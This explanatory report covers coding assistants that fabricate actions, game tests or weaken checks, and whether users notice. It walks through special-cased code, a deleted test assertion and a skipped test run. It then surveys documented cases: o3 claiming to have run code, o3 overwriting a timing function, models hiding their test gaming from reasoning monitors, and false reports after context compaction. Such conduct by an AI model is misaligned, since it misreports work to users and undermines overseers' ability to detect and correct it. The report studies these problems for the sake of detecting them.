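# Whether users notice fabricated actions and test gaming by deployed coding assistants

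## What are fabricated actions, test gaming and weakened checks?

A coding assistant is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project on a user's behalf. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant works on it, then writes a short account of what it did.

Sometimes that account is wrong, or the work does not do what it appears to do. This report names three such behaviours. In a fabricated action, the assistant reports an action, check or result that never happened. In test gaming, it makes a project's automated tests pass without doing what the tests are meant to check. A weakened check is a test, review step or other safeguard that the assistant removes, skips or loosens without the user's permission. All three can leave a user with work that looks finished but isn't.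 Whether users notice matters beyond the single project because user complaints are one way a developer can learn that a released model misbehaves.

### From request to work report

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the model gathers context, acts and verifies the result. Given the request "fix the failing tests", it might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the suite again. Each step is a tool call, in which the model writes a command, the software around it executes the command, and the output goes back to the model as input for the next step. The model chooses each step itself, so it may skip the final test run. It also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary request ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

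A coding assistant produces both code and prose. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the primary output is often the code on the user's machine, but every turn ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". This closing message is the work report. The assistant's work is also recorded in a transcript, which contains all messages, commands, tool outputs and, where the product keeps it, the model's reasoning. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's computer. A session is one continuous working conversation, with its transcript.

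Users normally read their own request and the work report. How much else they see depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code starts in a compact view and Qwen Code, a competing assistant, starts in a verbose one, according to Qwen's design document *Compact Mode Design*. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a keystroke in Claude Code opens a viewer with the detailed tool use, and calls to some outside services shrink by default to a line like "Called slack 3 times". Anthropic also offers a "focus" view that shows only the last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with counts of changed lines, and the final response.

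Permission modes and subagents also affect what the user sees. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the assistant asks before each file edit and shell command, so the user can look at each one. In Auto mode, the usual starting mode in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background instead. When the assistant hands part of a job to a subagent (a second model instance with its own working memory), the subagent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation and only a summary comes back. The assistant's work report can then be based on the subagent's own report of its work.

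A determined reader can check all of this in the transcript or the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new files. But Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the assistant's report often becomes the primary account of what changed. Later sessions may also rely on the report, since an assistant that resumes a long task starts from records of earlier work.

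### One function, four outcomes

Suppose a project contains a function called `parse_date`, which should turn text into a calendar date. So far it is only a stub that raises an error, and three tests fail:

- "5 March 2024" should give 5 March 2024.
- "31/12/2023" should give 31 December 2023.
- "29 Feb 2023" should give `None`, the programming language's value for "no answer", because 2023 had no 29 February.

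A user asks the assistant to fix the failing tests. A few minutes later, the assistant sends its work report: "Fixed `parse_date`. All tests pass." At least four different pieces of work could have led to this report.

In the honest version, the assistant writes code that splits the text into day, month and year, looks up month names and checks the day against the calendar. It runs the three tests and they all pass. The function also handles "7 June 2025", which is not in any of the tests.

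In the second version the assistant writes this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    if text == "5 March 2024":
        return date(2024, 3, 5)
    if text == "31/12/2023":
        return date(2023, 12, 31)
    return None
```

This is special-casing, a form of test gaming in which the code recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. The third test passes without a special case of its own because the function returns `None` for every string except the two on its list. It also returns `None` for "7 June 2025".

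The third version begins with a real parser that silently turns 29 February 2023 into 1 March, so the third test still fails. The assistant then deletes that test's assertion, the line that compares the function's answer with the expected one. The test still calls the function but no longer checks the answer, so it passes.

In the last version, the assistant edits the function and writes the report without running the suite. It has fabricated the test run, so the report misstates what happened even if the code is correct and a later run passes.

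| Version | What the user sees on the screen | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | The report, plus a short summary of one edited file and the commands | A general parser, then a test run with three passes |
| Special-cased fix | The same report and much the same summary | Two test inputs copied into the code, then a test run with three passes |
| Deleted assertion | The same report; the summary may count a second edited file | A failing run, an edit that removes the assertion, then a run with three passes |
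| No test run | The same report; the summary may count no commands | An edit, with no test command or test output after it |

"All tests pass" is true in the first three versions, so carefully comparing that sentence with the transcript would expose only the missing test run. Someone would have to read the code or try an untested date to find the special-casing, and check the changes to the test file to find the deleted assertion. Users often do neither, for reasons discussed later.

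Deleting the assertion is both test gaming and weakening a check, because it games the tests by loosening one of them. Each can also happen without the other. Special-casing games the tests but leaves every check in place, while an assistant that merges its own code without a required human review weakens a check without touching a test.

### What falls outside

A fabricated action is a narrow type of unfaithful claim, which is any statement in a work report that the transcript contradicts or does not support. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same definition and distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records can establish. One of their cases comes close to a pure fabricated action. An assistant reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart component, it had added only the supporting import. In another case,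 an assistant merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The assistant had performed all of these actions, but its claim of completion was still unfaithful. Of the claims they classified, 69 percent overstated success in some such way.

Evidence can also be indirect. When a report stated that an installation command had created a file, the annotators accepted the claim without a later check of the folder, because the file was absent before, the command succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. A missing test is not a fault in itself, but reporting a result that nothing in the record supports is.

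The first distinction is between the three behaviours and honest error. If the new `parse_date` reads "05/03/2024" as 3 May when the user's country writes the day first, and the tests never covered such a case, the function has a bug, but the assistant's report about the tests is accurate. Misreading a real result is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant that filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and then reported "All clean." The assistant did not fabricate the action, because the check ran, but its claim was unfaithful because the output it kept did not establish a clean result.

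An assistant can also disclose that its work is unfinished. "I hard-coded the two test dates as a placeholder; the general parser is still missing" describes the same code as the second version above, and the user can decide what to do about it. The disclosure has to say what is missing or untested. A user who reads only "let me know if you hit any issues" won't learn that the suite never ran. Yang and colleagues suggest, for example, that the report on a plugin that had passed only an isolated trial should give the trial's result and add that "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

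A bypass that the user authorised is not a weakened check either. A user can authorise one by saying "Drop the leap-year test, we don't need it", or by answering "yes" after the assistant has explained which assertion it wants to remove. "Just get it done" is not permission, because it doesn't show that the user knew a check was at stake. An assistant that deletes the assertion and mentions it only afterwards has still weakened a check, even if its report is accurate. Repairing a faulty test doesn't count as weakening a check. If the second test had expected 31 December 2024 because of a typing mistake, correcting the year would leave a test that still fails when the function is wrong.

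The definitions here do not depend on what the assistant intended, which is often impossible to determine from the outside. They require only comparing the claim with the record, the code with the purpose of the tests, and the state of a check with what the user allowed. An assistant that writes "all tests pass" without running them may have produced the sentence because such reports usually end that way, carried over a result from earlier in the session, or generated reasoning in which it noted the missing run and chose to leave it out. Only the last would leave a trace, and only if the product keeps the reasoning. Even simple causes can be hard to identify. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model judge (a language model that labels transcripts by a written rubric) to sort thousands of disputes between developers and assistants. The judge could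 not determine a cause from the log for about 48 percent of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting.

### Why training can produce these behaviours

Developers improve a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For code, the score often comes from running tests. If three passing tests score 1 and anything else scores 0, the special-cased `parse_date` gets the same score as the honest one. Deleting the assertion also works if the model can edit the test file. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing by means its designers did not intend. Other scores come from a human rater or a model judge who compares answers, and a confident report can raise these scores even when the work does not justify it. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld,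 a model trained to simulate the outputs of tools, which learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated outputs. This raised its scores from the judge but not its accuracy. In another experiment they cite, however, one persuasive stock answer with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons against a version of GPT-4. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and completed tasks because honest reporting is harder to measure. That is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis about the coding assistants in these sessions, since neither study tested the effect of changing the rewards.

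### From misbehaviour to correction

A complaint about a released model can improve that model only if the user notices the behaviour, objects to it, and reports it where the developer or the public will see it. The developer must then recognise the complaint as one instance of a pattern.

A user who accepts the special-cased `parse_date` might see dates start coming back empty two weeks later. The user has then noticed a symptom, but not that the assistant copied the test inputs into the code. Many people would assume it was an ordinary bug.

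The next step is pushback, a message in the session that corrects, rejects or disputes what the assistant did or said. Yang and colleagues open with an example in which an assistant claimed that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and reported the same missing-table errors. The assistant then found that its routine had been discarding every database instruction it was supposed to execute. The user could instead have fixed the routine without telling the assistant. Tang and colleagues count a misalignment only when pushback makes it visible, so their data exclude silent repairs. They warn that this misses some kinds of misalignment more than others, because developers tend to complain when the assistant violates an instruction but may fix a small coding error without comment.

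Pushback goes to the assistant, whereas a user report is a complaint that reaches the developer or the public. Reporting takes separate effort, and a user who has just received an apology and a working function may see little reason to do it. Other users skip the argument with the assistant and post directly on a public forum. In both cases, the developer still has to recognise the problem behind the report. "`parse_date` returns nothing for most dates" looks like a routine defect. Someone has to read the code alongside the tests to identify test gaming, and connect the report with similar complaints from other projects to identify a tendency in the model.

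Where a case has to pass through every step in turn, the losses multiply:

share corrected = share noticed × share of those objected to × share of those reported × share of those recognised

As an illustration, if half the cases survived each of the four steps, one in sixteen would reach the end. In real evidence, a count of objections combines the first two steps, noticing the problem and objecting to it. Twenty objections in a hundred sessions with a deleted assertion could mean that users noticed twenty deletions and objected to all of them, or that they noticed eighty and objected to only twenty. The catch rate, the share of actual instances that users notice, is at least as high as the share they object to, provided that the objections concern the deleted assertion and not another problem in the same session.

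## When have models claimed actions they never took, and who found out?

The earliest published figures concern invented sources. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a report on the model's safety tests, describes an experiment that used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor o1-preview's reasoning and final answers for 102,443 synthetic ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o was instructed to flag answers in which o1-preview knowingly gave the user false information or left out something crucial.

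The monitor flagged 811 answers, or 0.79 percent. In 389 of them, the answer was false and the reasoning showed some sign that o1-preview had recognised this. These cases arose mainly when someone asked for articles, websites or books that the model could not look up. One user asked for more references in a conversation about brownie recipes. The model's reasoning included a reminder that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should format plausible ones, and its answer then listed a dozen references that do not exist. An invented link implies a fabricated action, though it is not quite one itself, because the reader assumes that the model looked something up. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview misled the user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. Another 221 flags were for fairly harmless faults, such as an answer that broke off too early.

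It is hard to know how accurate the 0.79 percent figure is. The monitor was right 92 percent of the time on a small set of deceptive and honest outputs, but that rate can't be assumed for the large sample. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8 percent of honest answers there, it would have raised about 8,000 false alarms, ten times as many flags as it actually raised. Its mistakes on the small set may have been mostly missed deceptions, in which case 0.79 percent is too low, or the small set may have been harder to classify.

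### o3 and its laptop

Seven months later, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found o3, a successor to o1, making false claims about its own actions. Transluce had access to a version of the model before OpenAI released it in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but among more than 1,000 conversations, Transluce found 71 in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own, outside ChatGPT. These counts don't give a rate for ordinary use, because Transluce was looking for this behaviour and steered conversations towards it.

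When challenged, o3 often made up more. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 gave one that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. The user asked for the correct number, and o3 said it was lost because it had closed the program. To realize that o3 had invented the whole computation, rather than miscopied a result, the user had to know that it couldn't run programs.

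Transluce suggested one cause specific to reasoning models. OpenAI's software discarded the model's reasoning after each answer, so when a user asked "how did you get that?", o3 no longer had that reasoning. It could admit this or produce a plausible story, and training may have favoured the story. This would explain o3's later excuses better than its first claim, which it made while its reasoning was still available.

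Another explanation is that o3 was continuing the conversation as a person would. Someone who does calculations for a living could truthfully mention running a script on a laptop, and a model trained on human writing may produce the same sentence without planning to deceive. This explanation seems right for incidental details that gain the model nothing, but it is less convincing when the false claim makes an answer look checked, because a user or rater could well prefer a checked answer.

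Users of the released model soon posted their own examples. One said they had asked o3 where to get oatmeal, and it claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Another asked for sources, and o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations. These claims were easy to recognise as false because the model couldn't have done what it described. A false "I ran the tests" from a coding assistant is harder to spot because the assistant usually can run them. The next section covers test gaming, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in o3 at about this time.

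### Impossible tasks and ordinary traffic

In its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its o3 model sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported unfinished tasks as complete or invented past experiences. The card defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. This definition covers fabricated actions, but also answers that sound more certain than the reasoning behind them.

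While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave it tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting so. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't there, and others were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a web-browsing tool or removed the image that a question was about. OpenAI then measured deception in similar situations. On the coding tasks, the reasoning version of GPT-5 responded deceptively 17 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for o3. It did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

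OpenAI had trained the model on much the same situations, so an improvement there was likely. The figures for ordinary conversations are a better test of whether the honesty carried over. OpenAI ran a monitor over the chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's as deceptive. On an internal test set, 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive cases. If both rates held for real traffic, the false flags and missed cases would nearly cancel, and about 2.0 percent of GPT-5's responses would be deceptive (2.1 × 0.81 ÷ 0.84).

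OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, repeated several of these measurements and compared the new model with GPT-5.1:

| Share of responses counted as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that cannot be completed | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Browsing with a broken tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Conversations from, or representative of, real use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

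The first two columns come from the August card and the last two from the December one, so comparisons within each pair are safer than comparisons between the pairs. The coding row and the bottom row also measure different things, and neither gives the rate of false work reports in ordinary coding sessions. The coding row gives the chance of a false account once the assistant is stuck, while the bottom row covers all sorts of conversations, in most of which the model could presumably do what the user asked.

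From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, deception fell by almost four fifths in real traffic but rose by nearly half on the coding tasks. OpenAI explains the rise by pointing to a subset of those tasks in which the request didn't match the project. GPT-5.2 tended to try to write the missing software from scratch, which OpenAI calls "arguably benign" because the model made a real attempt rather than falsely claiming success without trying. If so, some of the deception counted on the coding tasks isn't fabrication. But the card doesn't give the size of that subset, so readers can't tell how much of the rise would remain without it.

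The definition of deception can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated GPT-5 for the August system card and later revised its analysis. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that a stricter definition cut the rate on one impossible coding task from 57 percent to 2.1 percent. That drop of about 55 points is slightly larger than the largest drop between neighbouring models in the table, from 61 to 11 percent.

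The figures for real traffic come from monitors that depend on the model's reasoning, so they may miss a misreported action that leaves no trace there. The behaviors these monitors count, according to the December card, include lying about which tools were run, claiming to work in the background when no work was happening, fabricating citations, and overconfidence. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's reasoning was somewhat less informative to monitors overall than GPT-5's. The largest declines were in two groups of tests, and OpenAI thought that measurement flaws might account for much of one of them. The fall to 1.6 percent is therefore probably mostly real, though a little of it could be deception that the monitor no longer detected.

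### A killed command with confirmed results

In July 2026 a user found a case in which looking for dishonest reasoning would probably not have helped. Users had found serious cases before, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in July 2025, but each step in the 2026 case looks unusually innocent.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a job that its author gave to Claude Code. The assistant started a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service and was supposed to save the answers in a file. The first two queries, A1 and A2, seemed to succeed, and their results appeared in the terminal. Then the system's time limit ended the script before it could save its results. The script stopped with exit code 143, which means the process was terminated from outside.

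By then the session was long, so Claude Code replaced the earlier part with a summary. This step, called compaction, keeps a conversation within the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results, and left out that the script had been killed. A new session, running on an older version of the model, began from this summary and treated both results as confirmed. The author did too, and passed them on to Claude's separate chat product, which also accepted them. The error came to light only when someone inspected the output file, which contained 11 attempts, all of them failures.

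No step in this chain requires an intention to mislead. The summary condensed what the terminal had shown. The new session had no terminal output to compare it with, and the summary didn't specify whether a result was in the file or had only appeared on the screen. When the assistant reported A1 and A2 as established, its report matched all the information it had. A monitor checking the second session's reasoning for signs that the assistant knew its report was false would likely have found none.

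The same thing could happen with the three date tests from the earlier example. Suppose the assistant runs them, two pass, and a time limit stops the run before the third. If the summary keeps "ran the tests, passing" but omits the interruption, the assistant can write "All tests pass" in a later session because nothing in the summary shows that the third test never ran.

This evidence comes from a single main incident involving one heavy user. The author observed three related failures within the same two days. In one, the assistant reported that a database synchronisation was working when it had been failing silently for twenty days. The paper calls the failure reproducible and gives steps for reproducing it, but does not report a series of repeat trials. It also does not fully explain the file. If the script died before saving anything, the 11 failed attempts may have come from another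 run. The author concedes that Anthropic has not documented compaction in enough detail to show whether the fault comes from its design, an oversight or the way the model happens to summarise.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) provides broader support for the mechanism. It examines why agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) fail after compaction. The researchers traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action followed a specific entry in the summary. The researchers compared those 29 entries with the outputs that the agent had received earlier and found support for only four, a contradiction in three, and no support for the other 22.

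These runs came from ten task scenarios, so many of them repeat the same mistake. Counting each combination of scenario and failure pattern only once leaves 19 cases, 15 of which followed a summary entry. The study included only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a summary contains a false entry, or how often an agent succeeds despite one. It does make it plausible that the July incident was not a one-off. At least one developer, Nous Research, already puts a notice at the top of each summary in its Hermes agent, instructing the model to treat the text as background reference.

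### Comparing the message with the command log

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) came closer to measuring fabricated actions than the earlier cards did. Its coding test counts misleading statements in the final message, including false reports of completed actions, checks or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such statements four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

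Those ratios compare two models, but a Codex user can't infer from them how often to expect a false report. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to draw out dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage it. The company also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra and had the runs labelled for misbehaviour. It counted about 53 percent fewer of the more serious flags than for Sol, but these covered misaligned behaviour in general, such as using privileged access without clear approval.

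Here too the judgement relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so the difficulty may not affect ordinary coding work much. Still, it is a reason to want a method that doesn't depend on the reasoning.

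In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Parikh, a researcher at Cornell Tech, tested three commercial coding assistants (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) and eleven models running in OpenCode, another program for coding with language models. Each of these 14 configurations went through six small coding scenarios three times, with nobody approving its steps. The test environment recorded what the assistant changed and which commands it ran. Parikh compared that record with what the assistant told the user, using simple counts and fixed lists of phrases rather than a model judge.

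One of the comparisons looks for three things:

- The assistant claims that the tests pass without having run any.
- It runs a destructive command and never mentions it.
- It edits files and then tells the user almost nothing.

Gemini CLI did at least one of these in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most configurations never did. Two of the three behaviors are omissions, and only the false claim about tests is a fabricated action. The published count combines all three, so it doesn't show how many of those runs included a false claim about tests.

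A zero from eighteen runs is also weak evidence of honesty, because a configuration that misbehaved in a tenth of its runs would still have about a 15 percent chance of misbehaving in none of them. And a list of phrases can miss false claims that the assistant words in an unexpected way.

Parikh also found that the same model can behave differently in different software. In scenarios where a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. If false reports vary in the same way, the rate a developer measures for its model could be quite wrong for a product that another company builds on it.

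In the July case, this method of comparing the second session's report with its commands would have shown that it never ran the queries. That wouldn't have been enough to identify a false claim, because an assistant that resumes a job often mentions work from an earlier session, and usually that's fine. The check would also have to cover the first session's log and take account of the exit code.

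The table lists who first documented each case publicly. An earlier user may well have noticed the same thing and told nobody, or told only the assistant.

| Date | Model or product | False account | Rate or count | Found first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Invented references and links | 0.38% of answers flagged as intentionally false | Developer: OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, before release | Code supposedly run on its own laptop | 71 transcripts | Outside tester: Transluce |
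| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Misleading accounts of impossible coding tasks | 17% of responses | Developer: OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | The same, including some good-faith attempts | 25.6% of responses | Developer: OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Claude Code | Output of a killed command recorded as confirmed results | One main incident | User: the author of *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | False reports of actions, checks or background work | Four times as frequent in Sol as in Astra | Developer: OpenAI |
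| September 2026 | Gemini CLI and Claude Code | Untrue test claims, unmentioned destructive commands or near-silence after edits | 5 of 18 and 2 of 18 runs | Outside tester: Parikh |

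## When have models gamed tests or weakened checks, and who found out?

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) reports, in a section called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", that the model occasionally gamed tests in settings such as Claude Code. It mostly did this by special-casing, but sometimes it edited the failing test to match its own output.

Claude 3.7 typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging the failures, and turned to special cases only when it kept failing. Contradictory tests and awkward edge cases made special-casing more likely. With `parse_date`, for example, the leap-year test might keep failing until, on the fifth attempt, the assistant adds a line that returns `None` only for "29 Feb 2023". Claude 3.7 often marked such a line with a comment like "# special case for test XYZ", so a user who opened the file could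 find it.

User testing still missed the behaviour. Anthropic says this was because the behaviour was infrequent in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts, but the card gives no rate, so it's hard to know what "infrequent" means. Automated classifiers caught it in training transcripts, and Anthropic reduced it before release without eliminating it. Detection also depended on where Anthropic ran the classifiers. Similar ones found no reward hacking in the model's reasoning across 9,833 conversations on varied prompts.

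Anthropic advised developers to ask the model for general solutions and to watch for many rounds of editing and testing on a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files. A developer watching for these signs would catch the deleted assertion from the `parse_date` example, but would probably miss a special case that the assistant wrote on its first attempt without a comment.

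### What developers see during training

A developer can observe test gaming as it develops during training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025) describes a reasoning model that, while being trained on coding tasks, found ways to pass the tests without writing the required functions. The model often stated its plan openly in its reasoning. GPT-4o, used as a monitor, caught about 95 percent of these cases when given the reasoning and about 60 percent when given only the actions and outputs.

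The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. The model went on gaming the tests but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the penalty mostly made the monitor less able to detect the gaming. OpenAI recommended against training on the reasoning this way.

Even without such a penalty, the reasoning can leave out the shortcut. For the Claude 3.7 card, Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice questions with clues to the answers and scored how often its reasoning acknowledged the clue. For clues labelled "reward hacking", the score was zero on both question sets. OpenAI's monitor may have done so well because a shortcut in a long coding task usually needs more written planning than a multiple-choice answer.

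*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures from training. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, used an automated reviewer to label a model's attempts at real programming problems. The reviewer looked for behaviours that could produce a pass without proper debugging, so a label marks a suspicious step that may or may not be a successful hack.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts with this behaviour that passed |
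|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The model passed 60.0 percent of the time overall, so tampering was associated with a lower chance of success. Task difficulty could explain this, even if tampering didn't cause the failures. If the model behaves like Claude 3.7 and turns to shortcuts when it is stuck, the hardest tasks will have both more tampering and more failures. Retrieving an existing solution was different because it gave the model working code.

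The Qwen Team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored the model's steps during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the rate solved cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If both are shares of all tasks, the combined score fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so anyone who saw only that score would have thought the model had got worse, even though it solved more tasks cleanly.

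### METR and the overwritten clock

METR found the best-known case from outside a lab. OpenAI's o3 was given a task scored by how fast a program ran, and it overwrote the timing function so that the scorer recorded a fast run however slow the program was. This both gamed the test and weakened the check, and the speed figure alone would not have exposed it.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of machine-learning research tasks, but in fewer than 1 percent on a larger, more general set. One possible reason is that o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. The model could evidently identify the behaviour as unwanted when asked, but this doesn't show that it considered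 the question while working.

By June 2026, cheating on tests had become a serious problem for measuring what models can do. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

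Those estimates differ by a factor of about 24. The lower one may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable, and the higher one includes credit for work Sol didn't do. METR doesn't treat either as a robust measurement. It found the cheating by reading transcripts, which few users would do after a run that appeared to succeed.

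### Tasks with no honest solution

Deciding whether a passing solution games the tests normally takes human judgement. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of that work by changing the tests in two existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, the description of `parse_date` might require `None` for an impossible date, while the altered test expects 1 March for "29 Feb 2023". An assistant that follows the description fails the test. The instructions give the specification priority, so any pass reveals gaming, and the pass rate can serve as the cheating rate.

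GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one version of the benchmark that used real software projects. Hiding the tests, making them read-only, giving stricter instructions, and letting the model stop and report the contradiction all lowered pass rates.

That rate roughly measures how often an assistant games a test once it meets a contradiction between the test and the specification. It can't be applied to everyday work, where most tests agree with the specification and a user may well want the assistant to treat the test as the authority. OpenAI's figures for deceptive answers on impossible coding tasks, covered in the previous section, have a similar limitation.

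Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also included an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. The company published incorrect numbers for it in May, gave the right ones in an August addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, and corrected the original card in September. Comparisons of models over time could therefore be wrong if they use figures from the May edition.

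*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, gives figures for two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The figures come from two tests, one that used impossible coding problems and one in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

| Impossible tasks on which the model hacked | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
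| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Screen use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Screen use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every row, but it still hacked on one in five coding problems when explicitly told not to. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the screen tasks when given the same kind of instruction. That increase may be due to chance, and the summary gives no sample sizes that would help rule this out.

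Anthropic also highlights whether its newest models disclose shortcuts. Anthropic (2026) describes two such tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. In one, the model could find the answer to a programming task, for example in a newer version of the software that contained the fix. Anthropic counted how often the model used that answer without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Opus 5.5.

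The other test used records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader to pass. Anthropic asked the model to summarise its work in those sessions, without asking about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 percent of the time. Every session in the test contained a hidden change, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model hides one.

The three kinds of evidence cover different things, so they can't be joined into a trend. The 2025 card for Claude 3.7 described special-casing without giving a rate, the impossible tasks measured hacking under pressure, and the 96.2 percent figure measures disclosure afterwards. A newer model could disclose far more of its shortcuts than an older one while taking just as many.

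Retrieving a known fix is also an unusual form of gaming, because the code may work well. A user who needs the bug fixed might welcome it if the assistant says where the fix came from. In a benchmark, it replaces the skill the test is meant to measure. Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own assistant, compared scores under the usual benchmark setup and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest setting fell from 91.16 percent to 82.03 percent under the stricter setup. Cursor concluded that newer, more sophisticated models game tests far more than older ones, although the increase was smaller for OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor competes with the companies it tested, but it also reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the study on one benchmark.

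### A perfect score and an unused library

A coding assistant can pass an accurate test suite without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) demonstrated this at Microsoft with GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They gave it a working data table for web pages and asked it to rebuild the table as a reusable library, using a different programming toolkit.

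The researchers' 222 tests operated the table in a browser. A library can be tested in a browser only through a page that uses it, so the tests ran against a small demonstration app that was supposed to call the library. The assistant never saw the test code. In six runs it had no access to the tests, and in the other twelve it could run them and see which failed. In half of those twelve, the instructions included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

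Without the tests, the assistant built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. With them, it scored 221 or 222 in eleven runs out of twelve. But in seven of those eleven, it had written at least one major function, such as sorting or column resizing, directly into the demonstration app, and the library's version was either missing or never used. In the twelfth run, the assistant never ran the tests, produced a genuine library, and scored only 161.

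To confirm that the code was unused, the researchers disabled it and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code stopped working. The same change in a sound Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

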